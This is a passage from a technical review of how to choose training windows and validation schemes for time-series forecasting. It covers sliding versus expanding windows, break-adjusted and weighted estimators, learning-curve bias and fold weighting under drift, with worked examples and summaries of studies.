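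*t0* (2026), which introduces another pretrained model, reports a smaller loss of accuracy from limiting the input. With a limit of 1,024 observations, the model came within 5 percent of its accuracy with a limit of 8,192. But most of the test series were too short to reach the higher limits, so lowering the limit often removed no data. Sikder and Pillutla chose only tasks with long series, so their figures are a better guide to how much accuracy is lost when a long series is shortened.

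The number of seasonal cycles in the context seems to matter more than the number of observations. When the *t0* model had only the last 64 observations, its error rose by 42 percent on hourly series and by 3.7 percent on daily and slower ones. Sixty-four hourly observations cover less than three days, while 64 daily observations cover nine weeks. In *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026) also found that lengthening the context from 120 to 624 hours cut the percentage error of the model Chronos-2 from 6.7 to 4.4 on Polish electricity data.

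Old data can make forecasts less accurate. The *t0* model forecast COVID deaths 22 percent better from the last 64 observations than from all 182, because the early pandemic was a poor guide to what followed. Michael and colleagues found that TimesFM's error on traffic counts fell from 36 to 21 percent as the context grew from 180 to 1,260 seconds, then rose to 22.5 percent at 2,460 seconds.

Networks trained for a single task lose the most accuracy when given long histories. The error of PatchTST, one such network, rose from 31.5 to 52 percent over the same range of traffic data. *Retrieval Mechanisms Surpass Long-Context Scaling in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) tested PatchTST and similar designs on ETTh1, a standard electricity benchmark, and found that a 3,000-step history worsened performance by more than 68 percent. Michael and colleagues attribute PatchTST's rising error to overfitting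 as its input grows, which is a problem of estimation variance more than of outdated data.

Limiting the history also reduces computation. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Building Energy Systems using Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) points out that in transformers, the network design behind most time-series foundation models, computation grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the history quadruples the computation. Together these results support using a fixed history long enough to cover several seasonal cycles.

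### Why this length and not another?

The main objection to a sliding window is that forecasters can rarely explain their choice of window length, w. Clark and McCracken describe forecasts based on an "arbitrary, fixed window size". The best length also changes over time. In Capponi and colleagues' tests, the shortest fixed window was the only one to beat a forecast of zero in the 1990 recession, with a squared error 0.9 percent lower. In the 2001 recession, the best long window had a squared error 11.7 percent lower than that of the zero forecast.

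As with split points, a researcher can try several window lengths and report the best. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) re-examined whether a very complex model could time the stock market, using training windows of 12, 60 and 120 months. A measure of the model's timing ability was significant at the 5 percent level only with the 120-month window and a particular range of settings, and that significance disappeared when the data were split at 1975. If three windows gave independent results, the chance of at least one false positive at that level would be 14 percent. Results from overlapping windows are correlated, so the actual chance is lower, but it's still above 5 percent.

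One reply is to take the length from operational practice, as with the trading desk that refits on four years of data. The reason for the window then doesn't depend on the test results. The same reply can also favour an expanding window, which Zanotti chose so that the test would resemble business practice.

The pace of change can also justify a particular window length. If conditions last about five years, or 1,250 trading days, a 250-day window is free of outdated data on 80 percent of dates. A 500-day window is free of it on only 60 percent, but has half the estimation variance. A sliding window saves the forecaster from having to date each change, but choosing its length well still requires some idea of how often conditions change and by how much.

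A forecaster with no prior reason to prefer one length can report results for several lengths fixed in advance. Readers can then see whether the conclusion depends on the window. If the same method wins with 60, 120 and 240 observations, it probably doesn't. The forecaster can also use the data to choose a length. *Which Past Matters?* (2026) describes a procedure that picks the length with the lowest estimated forecast loss. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found that the best context length varied with the model and the horizon, and advises choosing it on a validation period that ends before the forecasts begin.

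## The case for choosing the window from the data or combining several

A forecaster who fixes the training window in advance has to guess whether the process will change. The third position is that the forecaster should instead choose the window using past forecast errors, which give some evidence about which observations are still useful. Where that evidence is weak, averaging the forecasts from several windows limits the effect of a badly chosen one.

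### Why some outdated data can help

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that dropping all data from before a known break often discards too much, since the older data can reduce the estimation variance by more than they add to the squared bias.

The earlier example of a forecast that averages the last n observations shows how much old data to keep. If v of those observations came after a shift of size d, the excess error is d²((n − v)/n)² + s²/n. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives the share of the window that should come from before the break:

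(n − v)/n = s²/(2vd²)

Suppose 20 observations have arrived since the break. If the mean shifted by half a standard deviation, old observations should make up about 10 percent of the window, so the forecaster should keep only two of them. If it shifted by a fifth of a standard deviation, the best share is 62.5 percent, or 33 old observations in a window of 53. When the formula gives a larger share than the available old observations can fill, the forecaster should use all the data.

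Pesaran and Timmermann derived the same pattern for regressions. Data from before a break are more useful when the break is small and when few observations have followed it. They are also more useful if the noise increased at the break, because the older observations are then more precise.

To apply the formula, a forecaster needs the date and size of the break. Estimates of both are poor when the break is small or recent, which is when old data would help most. With estimated values, Pesaran and Timmermann's formula usually gave slightly worse forecasts than dropping the old data. Most of their other methods therefore don't require the size of the break, and some don't require its date.

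### Choosing or averaging start dates

These methods compare training sets that all end at the current origin but start at different dates. The forecaster has to set a minimum training length and an evaluation length, which is the number of recent observations that serve as trial forecasts. Pesaran and Timmermann used 10 and 25 percent of the sample. With 100 observations, the methods work as follows:

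- To use only data from after an estimated break, run a statistical test for breaks and fit the model on everything since the latest one. If the test finds no break, use all the data.
- To pick the start date with the lowest past error, take each start date from 1 to 65 in turn. Fit the model on data from that date to observation 75, forecast observation 76, extend the training set by one observation, and continue to observation 100. Choose the start date with the lowest MSFE over these 25 forecasts and refit from that date to the end of the sample.
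- To weight by past error, calculate the same 65 MSFEs but keep all the start dates. Refit from each one to the end of the sample, and give each forecast a weight proportional to 1/MSFE.
- To weight equally, skip the trial forecasts and take the plain average of the forecasts from start dates 1 to 90, all of which leave at least the minimum training length.

The last three methods can also include a break test. The forecaster then considers no start date later than the first observation after the estimated break, since a later start would discard good data.

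If the minimum training length is too short, some candidate models are fitted on only a handful of observations, and their forecasts can be extreme. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest at least two or three observations per coefficient. If the minimum is too long, no candidate window can start after a recent break.

The evaluation length is harder to set. If it is too long, the comparison favors start dates that did well some time ago, and if it is too short, the ranking depends largely on chance. Suppose that nothing has changed and the choice is between the average of the last 20 observations and that of the last 100. The longer average has the lower expected squared error, by 0.04s². But over 25 forecasts, the difference between the two MSFEs has a standard deviation of about 0.08s², so the shorter average will often have the lower MSFE.

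A long evaluation also limits how short the chosen window can be. In the example with 100 observations, the latest start date is 65, so the final model trains on at least 36 observations. If a break came at observation 75, every candidate window would include data from before the break.

Inverse-MSFE weights are nearly equal because most of each MSFE is noise that no window can remove. If that noise has variance s² and two start dates have MSFEs of 1.05s² and 1.25s², the second has five times the excess error of the first, but their weights are 54 and 46 percent.

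Feng, Zhang and Wang (2024) switch between the expanding and sliding windows according to which had the smaller recent forecast errors. With only two candidates, the choice is less likely to be due to luck than it would be with many. However, the switch comes late after a break, because the sliding window must drop some of its old data before its errors improve, and the improvement must then show up in the recent average.

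The choice of window, like any other tuning, has to be made inside the walk-forward loop. With 65 candidate start dates and 25 trial forecasts for each, every forecast origin requires 1,625 fits before the one that produces the forecast.

### Combining all the data with the data since the break

Clark and McCracken asked which sliding window is best after a single break if the forecaster may also average its forecast with that of an expanding window. They found that the sliding window should hold all the data since the break and none from before it. The old data should enter only through the expanding window. For the simple average, the best weight on the all-data forecast is

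a = 1/(1 + (d²/s²) × v(t − v)/t)

where t is the number of observations available and v the number since the break. The post-break forecast gets the remaining weight, 1 − a. In a regression with k coefficients and constant noise variance, d²/s² becomes the average squared change that the break makes to the forecast, divided by ks².

The table gives the excess error, in units of s², for 100 observations, 20 of them after the break. The previous formula determines the best single window.

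| Shift in the mean | All 100 observations | Latest 20 only | Best single window | Best combination | Weight on all-data forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 0.2s | 0.036 | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.61 |
| 0.5s | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.042 | 0.20 |
| 1s | 0.650 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.06 |

The combination helps most when the shift is small. With a shift of 0.2s, the best single window gives full weight to 33 of the 80 old observations and none to the other 47, although all 80 are off by the same amount. The combination gives each old observation a weight of 0.6 percent and each of the 20 new ones 2.6 percent, so it averages out more noise for the same bias.

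The weight on the all-data forecast falls towards zero as the break grows, and it also falls as more time passes after the break. With 80 old observations and a shift of 0.2s, the weight is 0.96 one period after the break and 0.61 after 20 periods. Clark and McCracken write that all the weight eventually moves to the post-break forecast, but if the date of the break is fixed, the weight on the all-data forecast levels off, here at 0.24. This makes little difference to the forecast, because by then nearly all the data in the expanding window are new as well.

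In practice, the forecaster again has to estimate the date and size of the break. Clark and McCracken did so with a test for a single break and used the forecast based on all the data whenever the test detected no break.

### Shrinking towards the full history

Clark and McCracken also tried a more cautious combination, which pulls, or "shrinks", the coefficients from a sliding window towards those from an expanding one. It uses Bayes' rule to combine a prior belief with new data, weighting each by its precision. The prior belief is the expanding-window estimate, with its estimated variance as the measure of uncertainty, and the new data are the observations in the sliding window.

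The observations in the sliding window are also in the expanding window, so they enter the calculation twice. For a linear regression, the formula gives the same coefficients as ordinary least squares on the full history with every observation in the sliding window counted twice. If the forecast is a plain average of 100 observations and the sliding window holds 20, the expanding window gets five sixths of the weight and the sliding window one sixth. The sliding window can have a fixed length or start at an estimated break. Clark and McCracken also let it start at the most likely break date even when the break was not statistically significant, since shrinkage limits the harm if there was no break.

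Clark and McCracken compared this with Bayesian model averaging, adapting a method Wright had used to forecast inflation. The method treats every possible break date as a separate model, adds one model without a break, and weights each forecast by the probability of its model given the data. The result depends on the probabilities the forecaster assigns to the models beforehand. With 100 observations and at least 20 on each side of the break, there are 61 possible break dates, so equal probabilities give the no-break model a less than 2 percent chance. In a second version, they gave it 70 percent.

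### Weights that fade with age

A sliding window gives an observation full weight until the day it drops out. Exponential down-weighting replaces this sudden drop with a gradual decline, so that each observation counts γ times as much as the one after it, where γ is a number slightly below 1. For a forecast of the mean from T observations, the weight on observation j is

γ^(T − j) × (1 − γ)/(1 − γ^T)

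With a long history, the estimation variance approaches s²(1 − γ)/(1 + γ). This equals the variance of an average of 39 observations at γ = 0.95 and of 199 observations at γ = 0.99. As with a sliding window, the variance never falls to zero.

After a break, exponential weighting reduces the influence of outdated data faster at first, but a sliding window eventually removes them completely. Ten periods after a shift, outdated data make up 74 percent of a 39-observation window but have 60 percent of the weight under γ = 0.95. After 39 periods, the window contains no outdated data, while the exponential weights still put 14 percent on them. The forecaster also has to choose γ, and Pesaran and Pick (2010) found in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows* that this choice largely determined how well the method did.

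Pesaran and Pick recommend a plain average of forecasts from windows of many lengths, each ending at the current date. Recent observations appear in every window and old ones in only a few, so an observation's weight falls with its age. With 100 observations and every length from 10 to 100, the latest ten observations have weights of 2.6 percent each, the fiftieth-latest 0.8 percent and the oldest 0.01 percent. The forecaster chooses only the shortest window and the number of windows, and in Pesaran and Pick's calculations both choices mattered much less than whether to average at all. They proved that after a single shift in the mean, the average has a smaller bias than the longest window alone, because the shorter windows contain a smaller share of data from before the shift. Its variance can be higher, so the average can forecast worse than the longest window if the shift is very small.

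Pesaran and Pick tested the method on weekly returns of futures on 20 stock indices, with data up to November 2008, during the financial crisis. Averaging the forecasts from ten windows of 15 to 156 weeks gave the lowest root mean squared error of the nine methods they compared, averaged over the 20 series. But this error was only 0.2 percent below that of a plain expanding window, and the difference between the two was not significant in any series on a standard test of equal accuracy.

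The averaged forecasts had a larger advantage over forecasts that used only data since the last estimated break. Averaging lowered the error by 3.2 percent, and the difference was significant in 8 of the 20 series. The plain expanding window also beat the post-break forecasts significantly in 7 series. Most of this benefit therefore came from not trying to date breaks, which a forecaster can also avoid by keeping all the data.

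### Choosing the length when parameters keep changing

Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2017) developed a way to choose the length of a sliding window when coefficients change over time, without relying on a break date. Djogbenou (2026), in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*, describes the method and extends it. The aim is to minimise the expected squared error of the next forecast given what the forecaster knows now. Apart from unavoidable noise, this error is the squared distance between the forecast and the true conditional mean, which nobody observes. The method replaces the true mean with an estimate:

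1. Choose a long pilot window, for example by Pesaran and Timmermann's method of lowest past error.
2. On the pilot window, fit a regression whose coefficients may follow a straight line over time, and use their values at the final date to make a pilot forecast.
3. For each shorter candidate window, fit an ordinary regression with constant coefficients and make a forecast.
4. Pick the window whose forecast is closest to the pilot forecast.

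The method depends heavily on the pilot regression. If the pilot forecast is poor, the closest candidate will be poor as well.

Djogbenou's extension is for factor models, which condense a hundred or more economic series into a few common factors and use those as predictors. The forecaster has to estimate the factors as well as the coefficients, so a short window makes both less precise, and the new criterion accounts for both sources of imprecision.

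Djogbenou tested it on simulated data with 100 to 600 periods and 100 to 300 series. The root mean squared error was 50 to 56 percent lower than with the full history after a break halfway through the sample, and 40 to 49 percent lower under gradual change. The 2017 method, which treats the estimated factors as if they were observed, reduced the error by 37 to 52 percent after a break and by 28 to 37 percent under gradual change. These gains are so large partly because the simulated changes were large, with the effect of the factor tripling and the intercept rising from 1 to 5.

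### The longest window that recent data don't contradict

Another approach starts with short windows and lengthens them until the older data differ too much from the newer. *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2023) gives a rule for this. A window is acceptable if, for every shorter window, its estimate fits the data in that shorter window almost as well as the shorter window's own estimate does. The forecaster uses the longest acceptable window. If the forecast is a plain average, the difference in fit is the squared difference between the two averages, so the rule rejects a long window when its average is too far from that of a shorter one. The thresholds determine how large a difference in fit can be attributed to chance.

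Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, apply similar reasoning to the evaluation period, to estimate a model's current accuracy when its error may have changed over time. Averaging errors over a long look-back reduces noise but may include periods whose conditions no longer hold. For each possible length, their algorithm calculates the average error and a margin for noise. It then takes the difference between this average and the average over each shorter look-back, subtracts both margins, and uses the largest remainder as a proxy for bias. It picks the length with the smallest sum of this proxy and the noise margin.

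For example, suppose a model's mean error is 1.5 over the last 10 periods and 1.0 over the last 100, with noise margins of 0.2 and 0.06. Noise could explain 0.26 of the 0.5 difference, so the algorithm estimates the bias of the longer look-back to be at least 0.24. Its estimated bias and noise margin then add up to at least 0.30, compared with 0.2 for the shorter look-back if the mean errors over even shorter look-backs agree with its own.

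Han and colleagues proved that the resulting estimate's error is no larger than their error bound for the best window length in hindsight, up to a constant and a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of periods. This also limits how much accuracy is lost when nothing has changed, though not to a particular percentage. The proof assumes that errors have a known range and that data from different periods are independent, which is a strong assumption for many time series.

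To compare two models, the forecaster runs the same algorithm on the differences between their errors. With more than two, the forecaster compares them in pairs in a knockout tournament. The candidates can be versions of one model trained on windows of different lengths, so the method can also select a training window.

Capponi and colleagues use such a tournament to choose the model and its training window together, with a separate look-back for each pairing. Choosing the window first can go wrong because different models may need windows of different lengths. In one example, they compare a linear model with a more flexible one while the true relationship drifts steadily. If the drift becomes 100 times slower, the window that minimises their bound on the error grows tenfold for the linear model but about sixteenfold for the flexible one.

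Their procedure reduced squared error on industry portfolios by 4.9 percent, compared with about 4.3 percent for the best fixed window, so its error was only about 0.6 percent lower. The monthly Sharpe ratio (the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation) of a trading strategy based on the forecasts rose from 0.30 to 0.33. In the 1990 and 2001 recessions, the procedure's squared error was 2.7 and 12.5 percent below that of a zero forecast, and no fixed window they tried could match this. The best fixed window is a demanding benchmark, because a forecaster in 1990 couldn't have known which one it would be.

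### What the methods cost when nothing has changed

The table shows how much each method increased the expected error relative to a forecast from all the data, in simulations without any change. The simulations differ in the number of coefficients and in other ways, so small differences between studies mean little.

| Method | Study | Increase in MSFE |
|---|---|---|
| Data after an estimated break | Pesaran and Timmermann | 1.7% with 100 observations, 0.2% with 200 |
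| Start date with lowest past error | Pesaran and Timmermann | 3.2%, 2.0% |
| Inverse-MSFE weights | Pesaran and Timmermann | 1.4%, 0.9% |
| Equal weights | Pesaran and Timmermann | 3.0%, 1.6% |
| Equal weights, forecasting a mean | Pesaran and Pick | 0.5–1.3% |
| Estimated best combination | Clark and McCracken | 0.8–2.8% |
| Shrinkage | Clark and McCracken | 0–0.5% |
| Bayesian averaging, equal probabilities | Clark and McCracken | 2.1–3.1% |
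| Bayesian averaging, 70% on no break | Clark and McCracken | 0.2–0.3% |
| Exponential weights, γ = 0.99 | Clark and McCracken | 0.6–1.3% |
| Window chosen for a factor model | Djogbenou | 0–8% |

All of these costs are well below the 15 percent or more that Clark and McCracken found for a fixed window of 20 observations.

Picking the start date with the lowest past error loses some accuracy because chance differences in those errors affect the choice. With 100 observations and no break, Pesaran and Timmermann's procedure kept only 82 on average. Adding a break test cut the loss from 3.2 to 0.6 percent, since the test seldom found a break and the procedure then had few start dates to choose from. Djogbenou also notes that a forecaster can test for instability first and choose a window only if the test finds some.

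The methods that lose the least accuracy when there is no break stay close to the full-history forecast, which also limits their protection when there is one. In the earlier example with 20 observations since a shift of 0.5s, shrinking a 20-observation window towards the full history lowers the excess error from 0.17s² to 0.12s². The best combination would lower it to 0.04s², but finding it requires knowing the date and size of the break.

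## What the averaged error measures under each scheme

Walk-forward validation averages the errors of models fitted at earlier dates, but the forecaster wants to know the error of the final model. With an expanding window, the average combines errors from models trained on few observations with errors from models trained on many. With a sliding window, it estimates the error of a model trained on w observations. Either average can differ from the final model's error, even if the process generating the data never changes.

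### A stable series with 120 observations

An example series has 120 independent observations with a constant mean and noise variance s². Each forecast is the average of the training data. The forecast origins run from observation 20 to observation 119, which makes 100 forecasts. A forecast that averages n observations has an expected squared error of s² + s²/n.

- The final model, trained on all 120 observations, has an expected squared error of about 1.008s².
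- A sliding window of 20 observations has 1.05s² at every origin, so its expected MSFE is also 1.05s².
- An expanding window starts at 1.05s² and ends near 1.008s². Its average excess error is s²(1/20 + 1/21 + … + 1/119)/100, or about 0.018s², so its expected MSFE is 1.018s².

Both tests overstate the error of a final model trained on the full history. Excess error is about twice the final model's with the expanding window and six times the final model's with the sliding window. But if the forecaster will fit the final model on the latest 20 observations, the sliding test estimates its error correctly and the expanding test understates it.

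Under the expanding window, models train on an average of 69.5 observations, but their average error equals that of a model trained on only 55. This is because the first 20 folds contribute 39 percent of the total excess error.

These differences are too small to see in one test of one simple model. If the errors are normally distributed, the average of 100 squared errors has a standard deviation of about 0.14s², which is 14 times the expanding window's bias of 0.010s². The bias matters more for models with many coefficients and when forecasts are compared on the same dates, where much of the noise cancels.

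### How small folds favour simple models

By the rough rule ks²/n, the gap in error between the test and the final model is proportional to the number of coefficients, k. In the example, each coefficient adds about 0.010s² to the gap for the expanding window and 0.042s² for the sliding one.

This can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a simple model estimates only a mean, and leaving out five useful predictors adds 0.06s² to its expected squared error. A larger model includes all five and estimates six coefficients. The table gives the expected squared errors in units of s².

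| | Simple model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Final model, 120 observations | 1.068 | 1.050 |
| Expanding-window test | 1.078 | 1.109 |
| Sliding-window test, w = 20 | 1.110 | 1.300 |

The larger model would forecast better, but both tests rank it second. The expanding test gets the ranking wrong when the omitted predictors are worth between 0.042s² and 0.091s², and the sliding test gets it wrong when they are worth between 0.042s² and 0.25s². The true range for the sliding test is probably wider, because the rule understates the error of short windows.

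### Bounds on the learning-curve bias

Li derived general bounds for this bias. Let L(n) be the expected error of a method trained on n observations, known as its learning curve. Li assumes that the process is stationary, that L(n) never rises with n, and that the gap between training and test data is long enough to remove the dependence between them. A fold with n training observations then has an expected error of L(n), and the average over all folds must lie between the errors of the largest and smallest folds. If T is the sample size and the final model trains on all of it, this gives

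L(largest fold) − L(T) ≤ bias ≤ L(smallest fold) − L(T)

No fold trains on more than T observations, so the bias is never negative. If the learning curve also flattens as n grows, the bias is at least L(average fold size) − L(T).

For the expanding window in the example, the basic bounds on the bias are 0.0001s² and 0.042s². The flattening curve raises the lower bound to 0.006s², and the actual bias is 0.010s². For the sliding window, every fold has the same size, so the bounds coincide and the bias is exactly 0.042s², the most an expanding window with the same first origin could have.

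Some methods violate the assumption about the learning curve. Li cites models whose error rises near the point where they have just enough flexibility to fit the training data exactly. For such methods, the bounds have to use the lowest and highest values of L between the smallest fold and T, and the bias can be negative.

For expanding windows, Li advises plotting each fold's error against its training size instead of reporting a single average. The analyst can then extend the curve to the full sample. In the example, the expected squared error averages 1.035s² over the first 20 folds and 1.009s² over the last 20, and a straight line fitted against 1/n would give 1.008s² at n = 120.

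On a single series the plot may be too noisy to use, since an average of 20 squared errors has a standard deviation of about 0.32s². It works better with many series, large test blocks or the difference between two models' errors. Even with more data, a falling curve in an expanding test may only mean that later dates were easier to forecast, because the training size and the date increase together. To separate the two effects, the analyst can train on several window lengths at each origin and score them all on the same dates.

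Choosing the best of several methods biases the reported error downward. If N equally good methods have average errors that vary by chance with standard deviation ς, Li estimates that the best-scoring method's apparent advantage is up to about ς√(2 ln N). For 20 methods, that is 2.4 standard deviations. A tuned model's validation error can be too high because the folds were small or too low because of the selection, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel.

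### Equal proportions in a study of ship fuel

Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, predicted the fuel use of a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker from its speed, draft and sea conditions, using 3.9 million records at one-second intervals from August 2024 to June 2025. In the standard expanding scheme, the test block stays the same size while the training set grows, so the ratio between them changes from fold to fold. They changed the scheme because they thought this meant the folds were not comparable, and they argued that it makes the average error hard to interpret.

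This version keeps the training-to-test ratio at 80:20. It divides the tuning data into ten equal parts and drops the first five folds. Each remaining fold uses all the data up to that point, with the first 80 percent for training and the rest for testing. Fold 6 thus trains on the first 48 percent of the tuning data and tests on the next 12 percent, while fold 10 trains on the first 80 percent and tests on the last 20 percent.

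Folds with the same ratio of training to test data still have training sets of different sizes, and the error depends on the size, not the ratio. The largest training set here is two thirds larger than the smallest. By the rule ks²/n, the average estimation variance in these five folds is 1.6 times that of a model trained on all the tuning data. The multiple is 1.5 for five standard folds that train on 50 to 90 percent of the tuning data, and 3.1 for nine standard folds that start at 10 percent. The reduction in variance therefore comes entirely from dropping the early folds. The modified test blocks also overlap, so the average counts some dates twice.

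After tuning, Chittamuru and colleagues refitted each model on all the tuning data and tested it on the last fifth of the full dataset. The table compares the validation errors from their expanding scheme with these test errors. Both are root mean squared errors in litres per hour, for models that use the ship's speed over ground.

| Model | Validation error | Later error |
|---|---|---|
| Physics formula with three coefficients | 94.1 | 86.1 |
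| Ridge regression, a linear model | 109.8 | 65.1 |
| XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees | 109.8 | 90.0 |

Validation overstated the error of the linear model by 69 percent and that of XGBoost by 22 percent. It also ranked the two models as equal, although the linear model later did much better. Learning-curve bias would normally be larger for XGBoost, which is more flexible, so that bias is unlikely to be the main cause. The later period was probably unusual because the ship's draft stayed constant, whereas it had varied in the training data. The dataset has millions of records, but they come from one ship in one year and cover only a few loading conditions.

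The study did not include the standard expanding scheme, so it can't show whether equal proportions improved the estimates. It did show that the choice of scheme can change the final model through tuning. With the same final training data, XGBoost had a later error of 90.0 when the modified expanding scheme chose its settings and 161.4 when unshuffled five-fold cross-validation, which trains partly on data from after the test block, chose them.

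### Matching the test to the final model

The calculations above show why validation should use the same training window length as the final model. In a stable process, if the final model will train on the latest w observations and every fold also trains on w, each fold has an expected error of L(w). The average over any number of folds has the same expected value, so it has no learning-curve bias.

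If the final model will train on all T observations, no test can match it exactly, because training a fold on all of them would leave nothing to forecast. The expanding window comes closest, and the remaining bias shrinks as the first forecast origin moves later.

When the process changes, the expected error depends on the date as well as the window. The difference between the validation average and the final model's error then has two parts:

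- The window mismatch is the difference, averaged over the past test dates, between the error with the test's window and the error with the final model's window.
- The period mismatch is the difference between the average error on those past dates and the error on the next date, using the final model's window for both.

Matching the windows removes only the first part. Suppose the final model and every fold train on 20 observations, and the mean shifted once, by one standard deviation, during the 100 test dates. The first forecast after the shift uses only data from before it, and the next 19 use some. The squared biases of these 20 forecasts add up to 7.2s², which raises the expected MSFE from 1.05s² to 1.12s².

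The next forecast has an expected squared error of 1.05s² if the shift is long past and the mean stays where it is, and 1.61s² if the shift came five observations ago. The test overstates the first and badly understates the second. The average is right for someone who will use the method for another 100 periods and expects one shift of the same size. A matched test therefore estimates how well the method does over a period with as much change as the evaluation period.

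With an expanding window, the share of outdated training data differs between the folds and the final model, so past errors are a less direct guide to the final model's next error than they are with a sliding window.

### Which past errors to average

Analysts choose the evaluation period separately from the training window, so they can train on an expanding window and average only recent errors, or train on a sliding window and average errors from the whole history.

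With an expanding window, a shorter evaluation period can reduce the learning-curve bias. If the analyst in the stable example averages only the last 40 forecasts, the bias falls from 0.010s² to 0.002s², because those folds train on at least 80 observations, but the standard deviation of the MSFE rises from 0.14s² to 0.22s². For a sliding window of 20, averaging fewer errors adds the same noise but leaves the bias at 0.042s².

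This is a bad trade for one simple model, because the noise was already much larger than the bias. The trade makes more sense for a model with dozens of coefficients. Because of Li's limit on training and testing, no choice of evaluation period removes both the bias and the noise.

A short evaluation period may also miss important conditions. Suppose an analyst wants a method's average error over the whole sample but tests it only on the last third. If the error in the untested two thirds could be higher by 0.3s² without affecting the test results, Li's bound implies that any estimate based on those results can be wrong by at least 0.1s². Averaging more errors from the last third would not lower this minimum.

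When conditions change, though, old errors may be a poor guide to the accuracy of the next forecast. Han and colleagues, mentioned earlier for their method of choosing the look-back length, drop errors older than a chosen age. Another approach is to keep all the folds and give the recent ones more weight.

### Weighting the folds

*Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (Baranovski, 2026) studies how these weights affect the choice of model. Following the matching rule, each fold trains on h consecutive periods, as the final model does, and tests on the period or periods that follow. The forecaster takes a weighted average of each candidate's fold errors, picks the candidate with the lowest average, and refits it on the latest h periods.

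Baranovski assumes that the further apart two periods are, the more their data distributions may differ, up to a maximum. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. From this, Baranovski derives an upper bound on how much worse the chosen candidate can be than the best one. The bound has three parts:

- Drift, which depends on how far each fold's data are from current conditions. More weight on recent folds makes this part smaller.
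- Estimation error, which comes from fitting each fold on limited data.
- Validation noise, which is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared weights. It also shrinks as the number of observations per period grows.

With 100 folds, the noise factor is 0.1 under equal weights and 1 when all the weight is on the latest fold. But as the record gets longer, equal weights put most of the weight on folds from conditions that may have nothing in common with the present, and the bound no longer rules out even the worst choice.

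Weights that decline geometrically with age fall between these extremes. Baranovski suggests halving the weight every h periods, which requires no estimate of the drift. With h = 5, each fold gets 87 percent of the weight of the next one, and on a long record the noise part is the same as with equal weights on about 14 folds.

In a simulation with four candidate predictors and ten observations per period, the most useful predictor changed slowly. With a long record, weighting all folds equally led to choosing the worst of the four. After 160 periods, the best results came from multiplying a fold's weight by 0.7 to 0.8 for each period of its age. This reduced the loss from a wrong choice to a third of the loss from using only the last fold. With only ten periods of data, equal weights did better than the last fold alone, with a loss of 0.023 compared with 0.066.

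The bound is far too loose to predict the size of a loss. On the real data Baranovski used, the noise part of the bound alone was about 200 times the actual losses. The bound is useful for showing which way the weights should move when drift or sample size changes.

### Earnings and flight delays

Baranovski compared three weightings (equal, last fold only and halving every five periods) on two records in which the best predictor changes. Each candidate was a regression on a single characteristic, trained on five periods and tested on the next. Baranovski treated all the data from a period as the population and drew smaller random samples for validation, so the true error of each choice was known.

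The first record covers the hourly wages of full-time US workers from 1975 to 2025. Sex was the best single predictor of pay until 1982, and education has been the best since 1983. With samples of 2,000 workers a year, using only the last fold worked best. Its main loss came in 1983, when sex had been the best predictor in every available test year. The switch to education came in 1988 with half-life weights and in 1990 with equal weights.

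With 100 or fewer workers a year, the last fold alone was too noisy, and its loss was three to four times that of the half-life weights. Most losses were small. Compared with the best rate of decline in hindsight, equal weights raised a squared error of about 0.28 by 0.0007 to 0.0019, or less than 1 percent. The last fold alone raised it by about 4 percent with 25 workers a year.

The choice of weights also mattered more when the training window was short. With 50 workers a year, equal weights did worse than weights that declined at the best rate by 0.0083 when each model trained on one year, but by only 0.0003 when it trained on ten.

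Baranovski first planned to start the comparison in 1990 but moved the start to 1981 after finding the change in 1983. The earnings record therefore shows how the weights behave around a lasting change, but it is not evidence of how common such changes are.

The second record covers US flight delays by month from 2010 to 2025. The candidates were departure hour, airline, origin, destination and day of the week. Departure hour was the best predictor in 137 of the 186 months tested. When another candidate was ahead, its lead was usually small and disappeared within a month or two. With 2,000 flights a month, weighting the folds equally selected departure hour every time, while using only the last fold selected whichever candidate had predicted best in the latest month.

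With 250 or more flights a month, equal weights did best and the last fold did worst. The table gives the extra squared error, in squared minutes, from using only the last fold instead of equal weights. Total squared errors ranged from 355 to 1,452.

| Flights per month | Extra error from using only the last fold |
|---|---|
| 250 | 5.6 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.56 |
| All flights | 0.35 |

Most of the loss at 250 flights comes from noise. Some remains even when the test uses every flight, because the best predictor last month is often not the best next month. Giving more weight to folds from the same calendar month helped very little, even without noise, because predictors that led briefly rarely led again a year later.

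The half-life weights were never the worst of the three on either record, so they are a reasonable default for someone who doesn't know whether changes will last. But at 250 flights a month, their loss was 2.4 times that of the best rate of decline.

In the smallest flight samples, learning-curve bias also reversed a ranking. With 25 flights a month, each fold trained on only 125 flights, too few to estimate a separate delay for each of 19 departure-time groups. Equal weights led to choosing day of the week, which has only seven groups, about 97 percent of the time. Baranovski counts this as an error because the target is a model fitted on all flights. Day of the week might well have been the right choice for a forecaster whose final model would also be trained on only 125 flights.

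### Comparing the estimates with later errors

A researcher can check how accurate a validation average is by setting aside the end of each series, estimating a model's error from the earlier part, and comparing the estimate with the error on the part set aside. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2019) reports a test of 11 estimation methods done this way on 62 real series, including water use, air quality, stock prices and river flows. The series had about 950 to 3,000 observations each, and all were half-hourly, hourly or daily except one, which had observations every five minutes.

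The study used the first 70 percent of each series for estimation, then retrained the model on all of that data and measured its error on the last 30 percent. The model was a rule-based regression that predicted the next value from past values. A linear model and a random forest led to similar conclusions.

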